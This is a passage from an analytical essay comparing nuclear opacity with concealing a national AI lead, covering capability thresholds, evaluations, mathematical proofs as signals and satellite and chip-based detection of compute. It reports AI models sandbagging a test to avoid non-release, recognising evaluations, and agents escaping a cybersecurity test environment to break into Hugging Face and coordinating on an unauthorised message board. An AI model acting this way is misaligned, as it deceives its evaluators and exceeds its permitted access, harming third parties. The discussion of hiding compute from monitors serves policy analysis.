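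The rival marker, a "significant quantity", comes earlier in a weapons programme. It is roughly the amount of fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium) that a state needs for one bomb. The IAEA sets it at 8 kilograms for plutonium. In 1979 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter and two co-authors argued that a government able to use a nuclear weapon within days or hours in effect already has one. ElBaradei took much the same view in 2004, replying "What's the difference?" when pressed on whether North Korea had turned its plutonium into weapons or only into weapon-grade fuel.

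In 1968, Rabin and Warnke disagreed about what marked the nuclear threshold. Warnke thought it was possession of the parts, while Rabin thought it was a test or a declaration. Because their governments never settled the matter, Israel could cross Warnke's threshold without crossing Rabin's.

Hymans thinks that replacing the test with the significant quantity would be a mistake, mainly because outsiders have to guess how much material a country has. In 2008 North Korea handed over some 18,000 pages of technical documents, which reportedly showed that it had removed no plutonium from its main reactor before 1992. If so, in the early 1990s it did not even have the material that American analysts were treating as proof of a bomb.

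He would keep the test as the marker but add an asterisk for any military-run programme with enough fissile material, because he expects armed forces to be more willing than civilian agencies to deploy untested weapons. There is little evidence for this refinement, since by his count ten states had crossed the nuclear threshold and only Israel and Pakistan apparently did so without a test. Israel fits the pattern only if its programme counts as military, but Ben-Gurion had hidden it from his own generals.

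Countries that stopped short of a bomb have had many different degrees of nuclear capability. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, count 32 states that have at some time been able to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium. Ten of these are or were nuclear powers, 17 others once had a weapons programme, and five, including Belgium and Canada, never had one. Some have moved in both directions. Taiwan, for example, switched its focus back and forth between energy and weapons. Partial capability can also be useful in itself. West Germany used its nuclear latency to bargain hard with the United States over what it would get for forgoing weapons.

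So the first premise is wrong if it means that nuclear capability is all or nothing, but it is more accurate as a claim about how governments behave. Hymans accepts the common picture of proliferation as a ladder, but adds that one rung "must be marked in red", because governments treat even a small arsenal as a revolutionary change in a country's position. He remarks that scholars devote great effort to explaining why states "go nuclear" and none to explaining why they "go aircraft carrier".

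Whitlark and Mehta offer some evidence that the nuclear threshold is more than a convention. Their research suggests that other analysts may have overstated how well nuclear latency deters attackers, though Whitlark and Mehta regard the question as open. If an enrichment plant deterred attackers as well as a bomb does, going on to build the bomb would hardly matter.

Opacity requires a threshold that other governments treat as a difference in kind. Physics can create part of that difference, and treaties and habit can create much of the rest. In principle, there could be such a threshold for AI even though its capability rises smoothly.

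### Candidate thresholds for AI

One candidate for an AI threshold is a single decisive ability, such as locating all of a rival's missile submarines at once. Nuclear powers keep these submarines at sea so that some would survive a surprise attack and could retaliate. A state might use AI to search sonar and satellite data for them. If the rival has five at sea, and the state has an independent chance *p* of locating each one at a given moment, its chance of locating them all is *p*⁵. That chance is 3% when *p* is 50%, 59% when *p* is 90%, and 95% when *p* is 99%.

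In this invented case, tracking improves gradually, but the rival fairly abruptly stops being able to count on retaliating. A state could refuse to discuss its tracking ability, but it would probably prefer the rival not to suspect anything, because the rival could respond by changing its patrols or building more submarines. With ten submarines at sea, a 90% chance of finding each one gives only a 35% chance of finding them all. Such a decisive ability may be AI's closest equivalent to a bomb, but it gives a state more reason for secrecy than for opacity.

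Automated AI research is the other candidate. If models could do most of the work of building better models, progress might speed up with each generation, and the first developer to reach that point could gain a growing lead over everyone else. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links the company's safety measures to what its models can do, includes a threshold for this.

The policy gives two ways to reach the threshold. In the first, a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In the second, Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate that would occur without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend would lead to still greater acceleration.

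On 10 November 2026 Anthropic said in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock-market flotation that it had met this threshold, as reported by Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, and said that it had not relied on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, its technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had said that this model did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the technical report describes a single model, while the amendment describes the expected course of the company's research.

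Anthropic's threshold is a much less clear marker than a nuclear test. Nothing visible happened on the day the company crossed it, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. The company may not know which day that was. In its original prospectus, filed in October, it warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards, and in a revised version a week later it admitted that this had already happened. Much of the evidence, in the company's phrase, "is derived from lagging indicators", meaning that staff have already done the research by the time test results show faster progress.

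The exact position of the line is also arbitrary. In August Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated from the company's private figures that it was 1.97. An increase from 1.97 to 2 seems unlikely to cause a diplomatic crisis.

Well-informed people also disagree about which side of the line a given model falls on. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the decision that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold. He writes of such decisions in general, "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." He thinks most of them are good, but he complains of being "gaslit" on this one and cites METR's estimate, then only days old, that AI was making research inside Anthropic go about 1.9 times as fast.

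The policy's other route, a model that replaces the whole research staff, would be a clearer threshold. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to it. If a government had such a model and its rivals did not, its secret would be more like Israel's, and outsiders could ask a fairly clear question, whether the government had the model. Even so, the answer would probably emerge in stages, as models took over programming, then running experiments, then choosing which experiments to run.

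The second premise is therefore true for now, but governments could make it false. The NPT made one point in nuclear development the basis for a legal status. If a future treaty banned fully automated AI research, or required states to declare it, every government would face the yes-or-no question of whether it was doing such research, and some would have a reason not to answer.

### How a hidden lead loses value

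The sceptic leaves out a difference that may matter more. An enemy would have nearly as much reason to fear a well-maintained Israeli bomb from the 1960s today as when it was new. An AI advantage, however, consists of being able to do what rivals cannot, so it shrinks whenever they improve.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam show how quickly this can happen. The exam is a set of difficult questions with checkable answers, written by specialists in many academic subjects. When *Humanity’s Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced it at the start of 2025, the best score on the full set was 8%. Within weeks OpenAI's research agent, deep research, had reached 26.6%, according to Fortune (2025). In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable as the same underlying model as Mythos with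 stronger safeguards.

Suppose that a state had secretly trained a model in January 2025 that scored 40%, and then left it unchanged.

| Date | Best public score | Position of the hidden model at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 8% | 32 points ahead |
| February 2025 | 26.6% | 13 points ahead |
| November 2026 | 74.2% | 34 points behind |

This model would have been a remarkable secret at the first date, but by the last date the public could rent a much better one.

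The comparison is rough because the two later scores come from systems that could use tools such as web search. The hidden model would also have improved with tools, though probably not by 34 points. An exam score is also only a loose guide to power. Phan and colleagues warned that a high score alone would not show that a model could do research independently.

A simple calculation shows what it takes to keep a lead. Let G be the size of the lead, r the monthly improvement in public models and h the monthly improvement in the hidden one. If public models are improving faster, the lead lasts for

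$$T = \frac{G}{r - h}$$

months. The best public score rose by about 3 points a month between January 2025 and November 2026. At that steady pace, a 32-point lead would last about 11 months if the hidden model stood still (32/3), and about 21 months if it improved half as fast as the public ones. If the public pace doubled, the unchanged model would lose its lead in little more than five months. Real progress is lumpier than this. Deep research alone would have wiped out more than half of the lead in a few weeks.

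To keep its lead, the state has to improve its hidden model at least as fast as the rest of the world improves its public ones, so it needs a new generation each time competitors produce one. A secret project has the advantage that its staff can read what other laboratories publish without sharing their own work, but it has to pay for each new model without income from customers.

A hidden model that was good at AI research would change this calculation by raising h, and if the effect were large enough, the lead would grow over time. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning having AI improve AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. But rivals can automate their research too, which raises r. A hidden lead would keep growing only if the leader gained more from automation than its pursuers did,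 and nobody yet knows whether that would happen.

Old models do not become useless when newer ones overtake them. A model that can find flaws in a certain kind of software can still find them two years later, provided that nobody has fixed them. Nuclear arsenals also need upkeep, and Israel has upgraded its missiles. But if a state neglects this work, its AI lead can disappear within a year, while its bombs may become less reliable over many years.

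### What this does to concealment

Each new generation of hidden models requires another large training run and another decision not to release the result, and more people learn about it. If each generation had, for illustration, a 10% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one of ten would be exposed is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Israel also had to protect its secret year after year, but the secret remained worth protecting even without a better bomb every year.

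An AI secret does not need to last as long as a nuclear one. If a lead is valuable for only 11 months, a laboratory loses little when the details come out in the twelfth. A laboratory may find it much easier to keep a series of short secrets than a single one for fifty years, especially if its employees know that each will soon stop mattering.

The loss of value also changes what outsiders argue about. Israel's critics and friends agree that the arsenal exists, and very little policy depends on its exact size. Every leading AI developer has unreleased models, so the important question is how far ahead those models are. One intelligence agency might estimate three months and another two years, and a rival's choice between negotiation, a crash programme of its own and preventive sabotage could depend on which estimate it believed.

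It will be hard to keep politics out of such estimates. Hymans objected that using the significant quantity required a great deal of guesswork even when the facilities were visible by satellite, and so invited political abuse of the kind that preceded the Iraq war. Estimating a hidden AI lead involves at least as much guesswork. Officials who want a bigger AI budget would have reason to favour a high figure, while those who want a treaty might prefer a low one.

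The lack of a clear threshold in AI capability does protect a state hiding a lead in one way, because no single leaked sentence would reveal much. In 1975 American officials feared that one such sentence would confirm suspicions that Israel had the bomb. An official who disclosed that a country had better AI models than the public ones would reveal almost nothing, and even an accurate figure for the size of the lead would soon be out of date.

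## Nuclear tests and proof of AI capability

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons often argue that a state must explode a bomb to know that it works, and that other countries will detect the explosion, whereas a developer can test an AI model in private. If so, an AI capability should be much easier to hide than a bomb.

A nuclear test can show the builders that their design works, alert rivals that someone has a bomb, and convince the rest of the world. American planners prepare for these uses separately. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is Nuclear Testing?*, the United States would need 24 to 36 months to prepare a test that produced useful technical data on an existing warhead, but as little as six to ten months to prepare one for "political purposes", such as a show of force.

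### The 1949 test and the 1979 flash

The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. Lavrenti Beria, the secret-police chief who ran the project, immediately telephoned an observer who had attended American tests three years earlier. "Did it look like the American one?" he shouted, according to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*. It did, and that resemblance was what mattered most to the builders.

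Soviet leaders wanted to keep the test secret because they feared giving the United States a reason to speed up its own weapons work, according to Burr's (2009) introduction to a collection of declassified American documents. They did not know that the United States had a system for detecting tests. On 3 September an American weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska with filters that trapped radioactive dust, and technicians found traces on them. The system had raised 111 earlier alerts, all from natural causes such as earthquakes. This time, further flights, rainwater samples and laboratory work confirmed an explosion, dated it to within a few days and showed that the bomb had used plutonium.

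President Harry Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September. Three days earlier, CIA analysts had repeated their estimate that the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in mid-1953. Some senior American officials refused to believe the news until they saw more evidence, according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point. The Soviet government replied without admitting to a test, and tried to give the impression that it had possessed the bomb since 1947. The discovery helped to prompt an American plan for a huge increase in military spending, which Moscow had hoped to avoid.

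The flash of September 1979, which Cohen attributes to Israel, was much less conclusive. An American satellite recorded a double flash, the pattern a nuclear explosion makes in the atmosphere, but the satellite was old, its two sensors disagreed slightly, and nobody could confirm any fallout. A panel of scientists working for the CIA found the signals consistent with a nuclear explosion. The physicist Richard Garwin put the odds at two to one in favour. He then joined a second panel, set up by the White House, and signed its conclusion that the flash was probably not nuclear. That panel suggested that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and thrown off debris that reflected sunlight.

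*New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) describes the political risk to the White House of confirming that the flash was an Israeli nuclear test. President Jimmy Carter had brokered a peace treaty between Egypt and Israel six months earlier, and a confirmed Israeli test would have required him to consider sanctions. A State Department official warned Leonard Weiss, a Senate aide, that he would destroy his reputation if he kept calling the flash a nuclear test. A senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency, citing underwater sound recordings, called the White House panel's report a "whitewash". In February 1980, Carter wrote in his diary of "a growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had carried out a test.

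Evidence from later research mostly supports a nuclear explosion. Wright and De Geer (2017), in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, argue that the satellite's shape would have carried most debris from a collision out of its sensors' view, which makes the meteoroid explanation much less likely. The Space.com article *The Vela Incident* describes a 2022 study of another satellite's data that found a disturbance in the ozone layer consistent with a blast. But in 2019 the youngest member of the White House panel still said the chance of a nuclear event was "as close to zero as it gets". Nobody has publicly proved who was responsible.

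If Israel did carry out a nuclear test, its scientists presumably learned what they needed. American intelligence officers noticed, and many of them concluded that Israel had tested a weapon, but the world never had to accept that conclusion. Whether a test convinces the world depends partly on whether the governments that detect it are willing to say so.

### Bombs that need no test

A bomb-maker also needs a test less than the contrast with AI suggests. The Hiroshima bomb, which had not been tested, was a gun-type weapon, which fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. South Africa built its devices on the same principle and never tested one. The Arms Control Association's *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing* judges that a state could secretly build a gun-type bomb "with reasonable confidence" under a test ban. It could also copy an early implosion bomb,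 which uses explosives to compress its nuclear core, though with more difficulty and less confidence. No state could have much confidence in a new, untested hydrogen bomb.

Fetter (1992), in *Reasons for Nuclear Testing*, goes further and argues that a state could have high confidence in any first-generation design without a nuclear test. Sweden reportedly designed such a bomb in the 1950s. Fetter also argues that every declared nuclear power except the United States carried out its first test as much to inform the world as to check the design. This fits the Soviet Union poorly, since it tried hard to keep its first test secret, but it is plausible for countries that wanted recognition as great powers.

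Fetter also distinguishes a warhead's reliability, meaning how often it would work, from confidence, meaning how strongly the people responsible believe it would. The two can differ widely without tests, and deterrence depends on belief. A test may therefore be meant to convince the builders' own superiors. Fetter wonders whether Iraq's military leaders would have trusted their scientists' assurances about an untested bomb or demanded a demonstration.

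States can hide some nuclear tests, but those tests are of little use to a beginner. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) explains that outsiders have essentially no way to remotely detect a test with a tiny nuclear yield. Its committee found no significant advantage to a state from tests below the equivalent of one ton of explosive. A state learns more from larger tests, but its overall risk of being caught grows with each one. If it has a 90% chance of hiding each test, it has only a 73% chance of hiding three (0.9³).

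### What a developer learns from private tests

An AI developer faces no such trade-off. Its equivalent of a nuclear test is an evaluation, in which the model attempts a set of tasks and software or human judges score the results. The developer can run an evaluation thousands of times on unfinished versions of the model. Evaluations produce no seismic waves or radioactive dust, so outsiders normally have nothing to detect.

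The results are harder to interpret than an explosion, however. A bomb releases a certain amount of energy, but a model's score depends on its instructions, its tools and how many attempts it gets. Suppose that a model solves a certain kind of problem on 5% of attempts, and that the developer can easily recognise a correct solution. With one attempt per problem, it will solve about 5% of them. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

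$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$$

The first evaluation would suggest that the model can barely do the task, and the second that it nearly always can. A developer that ran only the first might not know how capable its model is.

ExploitGym, a benchmark that university researchers published in May 2026, measures whether a model can turn a reported software flaw into a working attack. Its 898 tasks are based on flaws in widely used software. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes the finding that Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded less often than the older Claude Opus 4.6. The newer model often gave up early because it had judged a flaw impossible to exploit. Its lower score therefore reflected giving up early as well as a lack of skill, and different instructions might have raised it.

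Safety training can also hide an ability, since a model may refuse a task it could perform. According to OpenAI's technical report on its July 2026 cybersecurity tests, the company disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true capabilities. Disabling safeguards helps, but it cannot reveal an ability that nobody thought to test.

Some models also recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had sometimes said during safety tests that it thought it was being tested. In the same month, OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research described an experiment in which OpenAI's model o3, during a chemistry test, found a document indicating that a model that scored too high would not be released. It then deliberately answered some questions wrongly. The researchers had designed the situation to give the model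 a reason to underperform, so the result does not show how often this happens in ordinary testing. But it does mean that a developer cannot treat a low score as proof that a model lacks an ability.

Private evaluations of AI models are much cheaper than nuclear tests and easier to hide, but they are often less conclusive for the builder. A government that declined to discuss its best model's abilities might therefore not fully know them.

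### Why silence may not be believed

A private evaluation does not alert or convince anyone else. That suits a state that wants secrecy, but not one that wants to deter its rivals. Horschig (2025) writes that North Korea tested its weapons partly to make them more reliable and partly to demonstrate its progress. An AI developer that keeps its results private can use them to make its systems more reliable, but not to demonstrate its progress.

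*Deterrence and the Handicap Principle* treats nuclear tests as costly signals, meaning acts that persuade others because they disadvantage whoever performs them. States that test accept sanctions and political penalties, which suggests that they are serious. A nuclear explosion is also persuasive for the simpler reason that a state cannot set one off without a bomb.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why this matters. Let p be the chance that a rival initially gives to a state's having a large AI lead. Let a be the chance that a state with such a lead would produce a certain signal, and b the chance that a state without one would produce it. After seeing the signal, the rival should put the chance of a lead at

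$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has a hidden AI lead. If states with and without a lead are equally likely to say "no comment", hearing it leaves the estimate at 20%. Now suppose an impressive test score leaks. If a state with a lead would let this happen 60% of the time, and a state without one would fake such a leak 30% of the time, the estimate rises only to 33%. A nuclear explosion would raise a rival's belief that a state has a bomb to nearly 100%, because a state without a bomb could almost never produce such an explosion.

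Evidence other than nuclear tests convinced Israel's neighbours long ago that it had nuclear weapons. A state with an undeclared AI lead would find it harder to convince its rivals. They would readily believe that it had an unreleased model, but would have little reason to believe that the model was exceptional.

Bluffing is easier with AI than with nuclear weapons. A state could claim high scores on tests whose questions its model had already seen in training, or stage a demonstration in which human experts secretly did the hard parts. Khrushchev also made false claims about Soviet rockets, but rockets are physical objects that other countries could eventually look for and count.

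One remedy is to let an outsider examine the model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a risk assessment METR published in May 2026. An examiner could in principle vouch for a hidden capability without revealing the model. But the audience would have to trust the examiner, and the Chinese government would have little reason to take an American nonprofit's word about American companies.

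### Mathematical proofs as demonstrations

Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Anyone can multiply 83 by 97 and get 8,051, but finding the two factors of 8,051 takes longer. Similarly, a state or company could publish a mathematical proof that is extremely hard to find, and its rivals could check it without trusting the publisher or having access to the model.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 tightly limits how far the number of primes up to any point can stray from a standard estimate. Many mathematicians considered it the most important unsolved problem in their field. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous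 problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that a group of independent mathematicians announced the next day that several different checking programs had confirmed all the steps.

Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that software cannot do all the checking, because experts also have to make sure that the statement proved in Lean really is the Riemann hypothesis. Two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof of the classical conjecture within a day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Mathematicians in a rival country could repeat the checks with software they had written themselves.

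In Bayes' rule, such a proof makes b, the chance that a state without a large lead would publish one, very small. If a state with a large lead would publish a proof 50% of the time, and a state without one would manage to do so only 1% of the time, the rival's estimate that the state has a large lead rises from 20% to 93%. These figures are invented, but 167 years of failure by human mathematicians suggest that b was low.

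A proof can also reveal little about how its makers found it, whereas radioactive dust showed the Americans in 1949 what the Soviet bomb was made of. When Alpöge tried to turn the Lean code into an ordinary written proof, he got more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Rivals could be sure the theorem was true and still learn almost nothing about how to build the model.

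They would also remain unsure what the model could do alone. By Alpöge's account, he guided the search himself and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. An outsider could not tell from the 17 million lines of code how much each had contributed. The proof also doesn't show how much computing it took, how many other problems the model had failed to solve, or whether skill in number theory would carry over to planning military operations. A rival could settle some of these doubts by choosing the problem itself and setting a deadline, although human experts could still be secretly helping the model.

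Mathematical proofs become weaker evidence of a lead as other developers catch up. In September 2026 OpenAI had announced a solution to another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and the blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that the company had fully formalized its results in Lean. With at least two companies producing work of this kind, another major theorem would show that its developer had kept up, but not necessarily that it was ahead. Some abilities are also unsuited to public demonstration. A state could prove that it can break a rival's encryption by publishing the method, but the rival would then change its codes.

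### Tests that became visible by accident

In summer 2026 private evaluations unintentionally alerted the outside world to what AI models could do. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems. It could not identify the model behind them. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. It had been running them on a test called ExploitGym, and they had left the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to get the solutions.

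OpenAI's first statement mentioned two models, the known GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one that it called "even more capable". Some outsiders doubted that this account was complete. Within days, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported calls for more transparency. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* added that the unreleased model was for internal research only, had mainly driven the incident, and was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. If it was more capable at a similar scale, the improvement probably came from better training methods, and a rival would want to know that.

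The company let outside investigators see much more than this. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a total of six days' work on OpenAI's premises. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Greenblatt works, says that OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had attacked Hugging Face. The public therefore learned that an unreleased model existed, that it could get into a real company's systems, and that large numbers of its agents could work together for days.

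Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened. The episode also shows how an evaluation can overstate ability, because a model that obtains the solutions may score highly on problems it could not otherwise solve.

Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents between 30 July and 9 September, in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described their environment as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. Outsiders learned that OpenAI was not the only company with models that could do this.

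These accidents weaken the claim that AI tests leave no trace, at least for tests of hacking ability. A model that is better at breaking into computers is also more likely to break out of its test environment. A government laboratory could reduce this risk by physically disconnecting its test machines from outside networks. If a model escaped anyway, the laboratory might not identify itself as OpenAI did. The victim would then have good evidence of an attack by a capable model but, as with the flash of 1979, no proof of who was responsible.

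## What computing facilities reveal

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need electricity and give off heat, even if a laboratory disconnects its test machines from the internet. Researchers therefore hope that governments could monitor AI through data centres, much as inspectors monitor nuclear programmes through reactors. Satellites can find most of the big ones, and sales records show roughly who owns the chips, but working out how good a model those chips have produced is much harder.

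### Reactors, centrifuges and chips

A state can make either plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a bomb, and plutonium production is much easier to detect. To get plutonium, it irradiates uranium in a reactor and then separates the plutonium from the used fuel in a chemical plant. The reactor needs a substantial cooling system, and the chemical plant releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that instruments can detect from some distance away. To get highly enriched uranium, the state can use centrifuges, rapidly spinning cylinders that concentrate the useful form of the metal. Enough centrifuges for a bomb a year can fit in an ordinary industrial building and need little electricity. Iran put an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, and the American, British and French leaders exposed it in 2009.

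A large AI data centre resembles the reactor because its chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, which the operator must release outdoors. A small one is more like the centrifuge plant. Chips emit no radiation, so an inspector cannot use a radiation detector to find them in a warehouse.

### How analysts size up a data centre

The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, analysts find sites through news reports, permits, company statements and satellite images. They look for a combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They then count the cooling units and fans, estimate how much heat these can remove, and infer how much power the computers use. Dividing that figure by the power needed for a chip of the likely type gives an estimate of the number of chips.

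Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much outsiders can learn about a computing facility. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* concludes that the first building was running by June 2025, partly because satellite images showed the coloured smears that moving fan blades leave. For another building, it also notes the cars parked in front. It estimates that the site has 170 megawatts (MW) of computing power and about 81,000 H100-equivalents, based on the cooling equipment, company disclosures and the chips available to Huawei.

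Each step in this chain adds error. Epoch AI thinks its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For Horinger, that range would run from about 58,000 to 113,000 H100-equivalents, even if the analysts had identified the chips correctly. They once mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of its size. One of Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside.

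Images are more reliable for tracking construction. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares this claim with an image from earlier that month, which shows unfinished foundations. The same study describes satellite imagery as poorly suited to discovering data centres or monitoring what happens in them after construction.

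On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. A year earlier the figure was 15%, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Much of the remainder is probably unexamined rather than hidden, since the analysts prioritize the largest sites and most sites in the database are American.

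### Where satellite detection fails

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that outsiders can find most facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 MW, mainly because of their cooling equipment. They also conclude that detection becomes much harder below that size.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
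| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units beside a 12-metre container | Ordinary businesses of many kinds |

Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW computing facility fits on roughly 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building would look unusual.

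The 10 MW figure rests on a small study. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program meant to distinguish data centres from other buildings. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the results would fit a limit of 4 MW equally well. The four misses could also be partly chance, since a program that detected half of all small data centres would miss four in a row one time in sixteen.

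Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better than researchers with public data. The facts about cooling towers are a separate reason to expect detection to be difficult around this size. Ten megawatts is a reasonable rough guide, but a treaty should not treat it as a hard limit.

It also applies only to operators who are not trying to hide. When a state is hiding its facilities, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. Such a facility could be underground, and Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that governments already have ways to detect underground construction. Vibration sensors have to be near the site, however, so they can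 help confirm a suspicion but cannot be used to search a whole country.

### Counting the chips

Outsiders can also track the chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced ones, and only three firms make the special memory they need. If analysts know how many chips exist and where most of them went, the number unaccounted for is a rough upper limit on how many anyone could be hiding.

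Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming owners, and about 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of these and leave about a million unaccounted for. These counts are probably in H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total.

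The remainder is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April the analysts found they had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which had inflated it by around a million H100-equivalents. That error was as large as the entire amount Koopmanschap and Barten expect to stay untraced. The total is also growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

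Smuggling makes the count even harder. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China by the end of 2025 in breach of American export controls, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI started with indictments and press investigations, which together alleged that almost 300,000 had been diverted, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It combined the result with a separate estimate of sales on China's grey market. Mismatched trade statistics are another clue. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of the corresponding exports.

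Nuclear inspectors face a similar difficulty at large plants. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, the 8 kilograms that the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb is a thousandth of the total. A thousandth of 20.2 million chips is about 20,000, enough to train a very large model. But inspectors can weigh and seal plutonium where it is stored, while analysts mostly infer the number of chips from company accounts.

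### A secret training run, worked through

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates what a hidden project would need to train a model with 10²⁷ operations in two years. This is about 26 times as much computation as Meta used for Llama 3.1. An H100 can perform 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 8-bit precision that Parshall assumes. If the chips achieve 40% of that and run without a break for 740 days, the project needs

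$$\frac{10^{27}}{(1.979 \times 10^{15}) \times 0.4 \times (740 \times 86{,}400)} \approx 19{,}800$$

chips. Each draws about one kilowatt, including its share of the server, and cooling adds some 60%, so the whole facility uses about 32 MW day and night. That is more than the 24 MW of heat that Israel declared for its reactor at Dimona.

Such a site would be well above the minimum size that satellites can detect, so its operator might try to hide its power use within that of a large factory. Parshall assumes that the factory would need to use at least five times as much power as the hidden computers for the addition to go unnoticed. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use that much, so inspectors could visit them all. These sites are all in well-documented industries such as oil refining, metal smelting and chipmaking. The factor of five is a judgement, and more sites could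 hide the computers if a larger addition could go unnoticed.

The two-year schedule also assumes that a treaty has slowed AI progress. A run is not worth starting if someone who starts later, with better chips and methods, would finish first. Parshall estimates that, at today's pace of progress, the longest run worth starting is about four and a half months. To complete 10²⁷ operations in that time, a project would need about 107,000 H100s and 170 MW of power, which would be much harder to hide.

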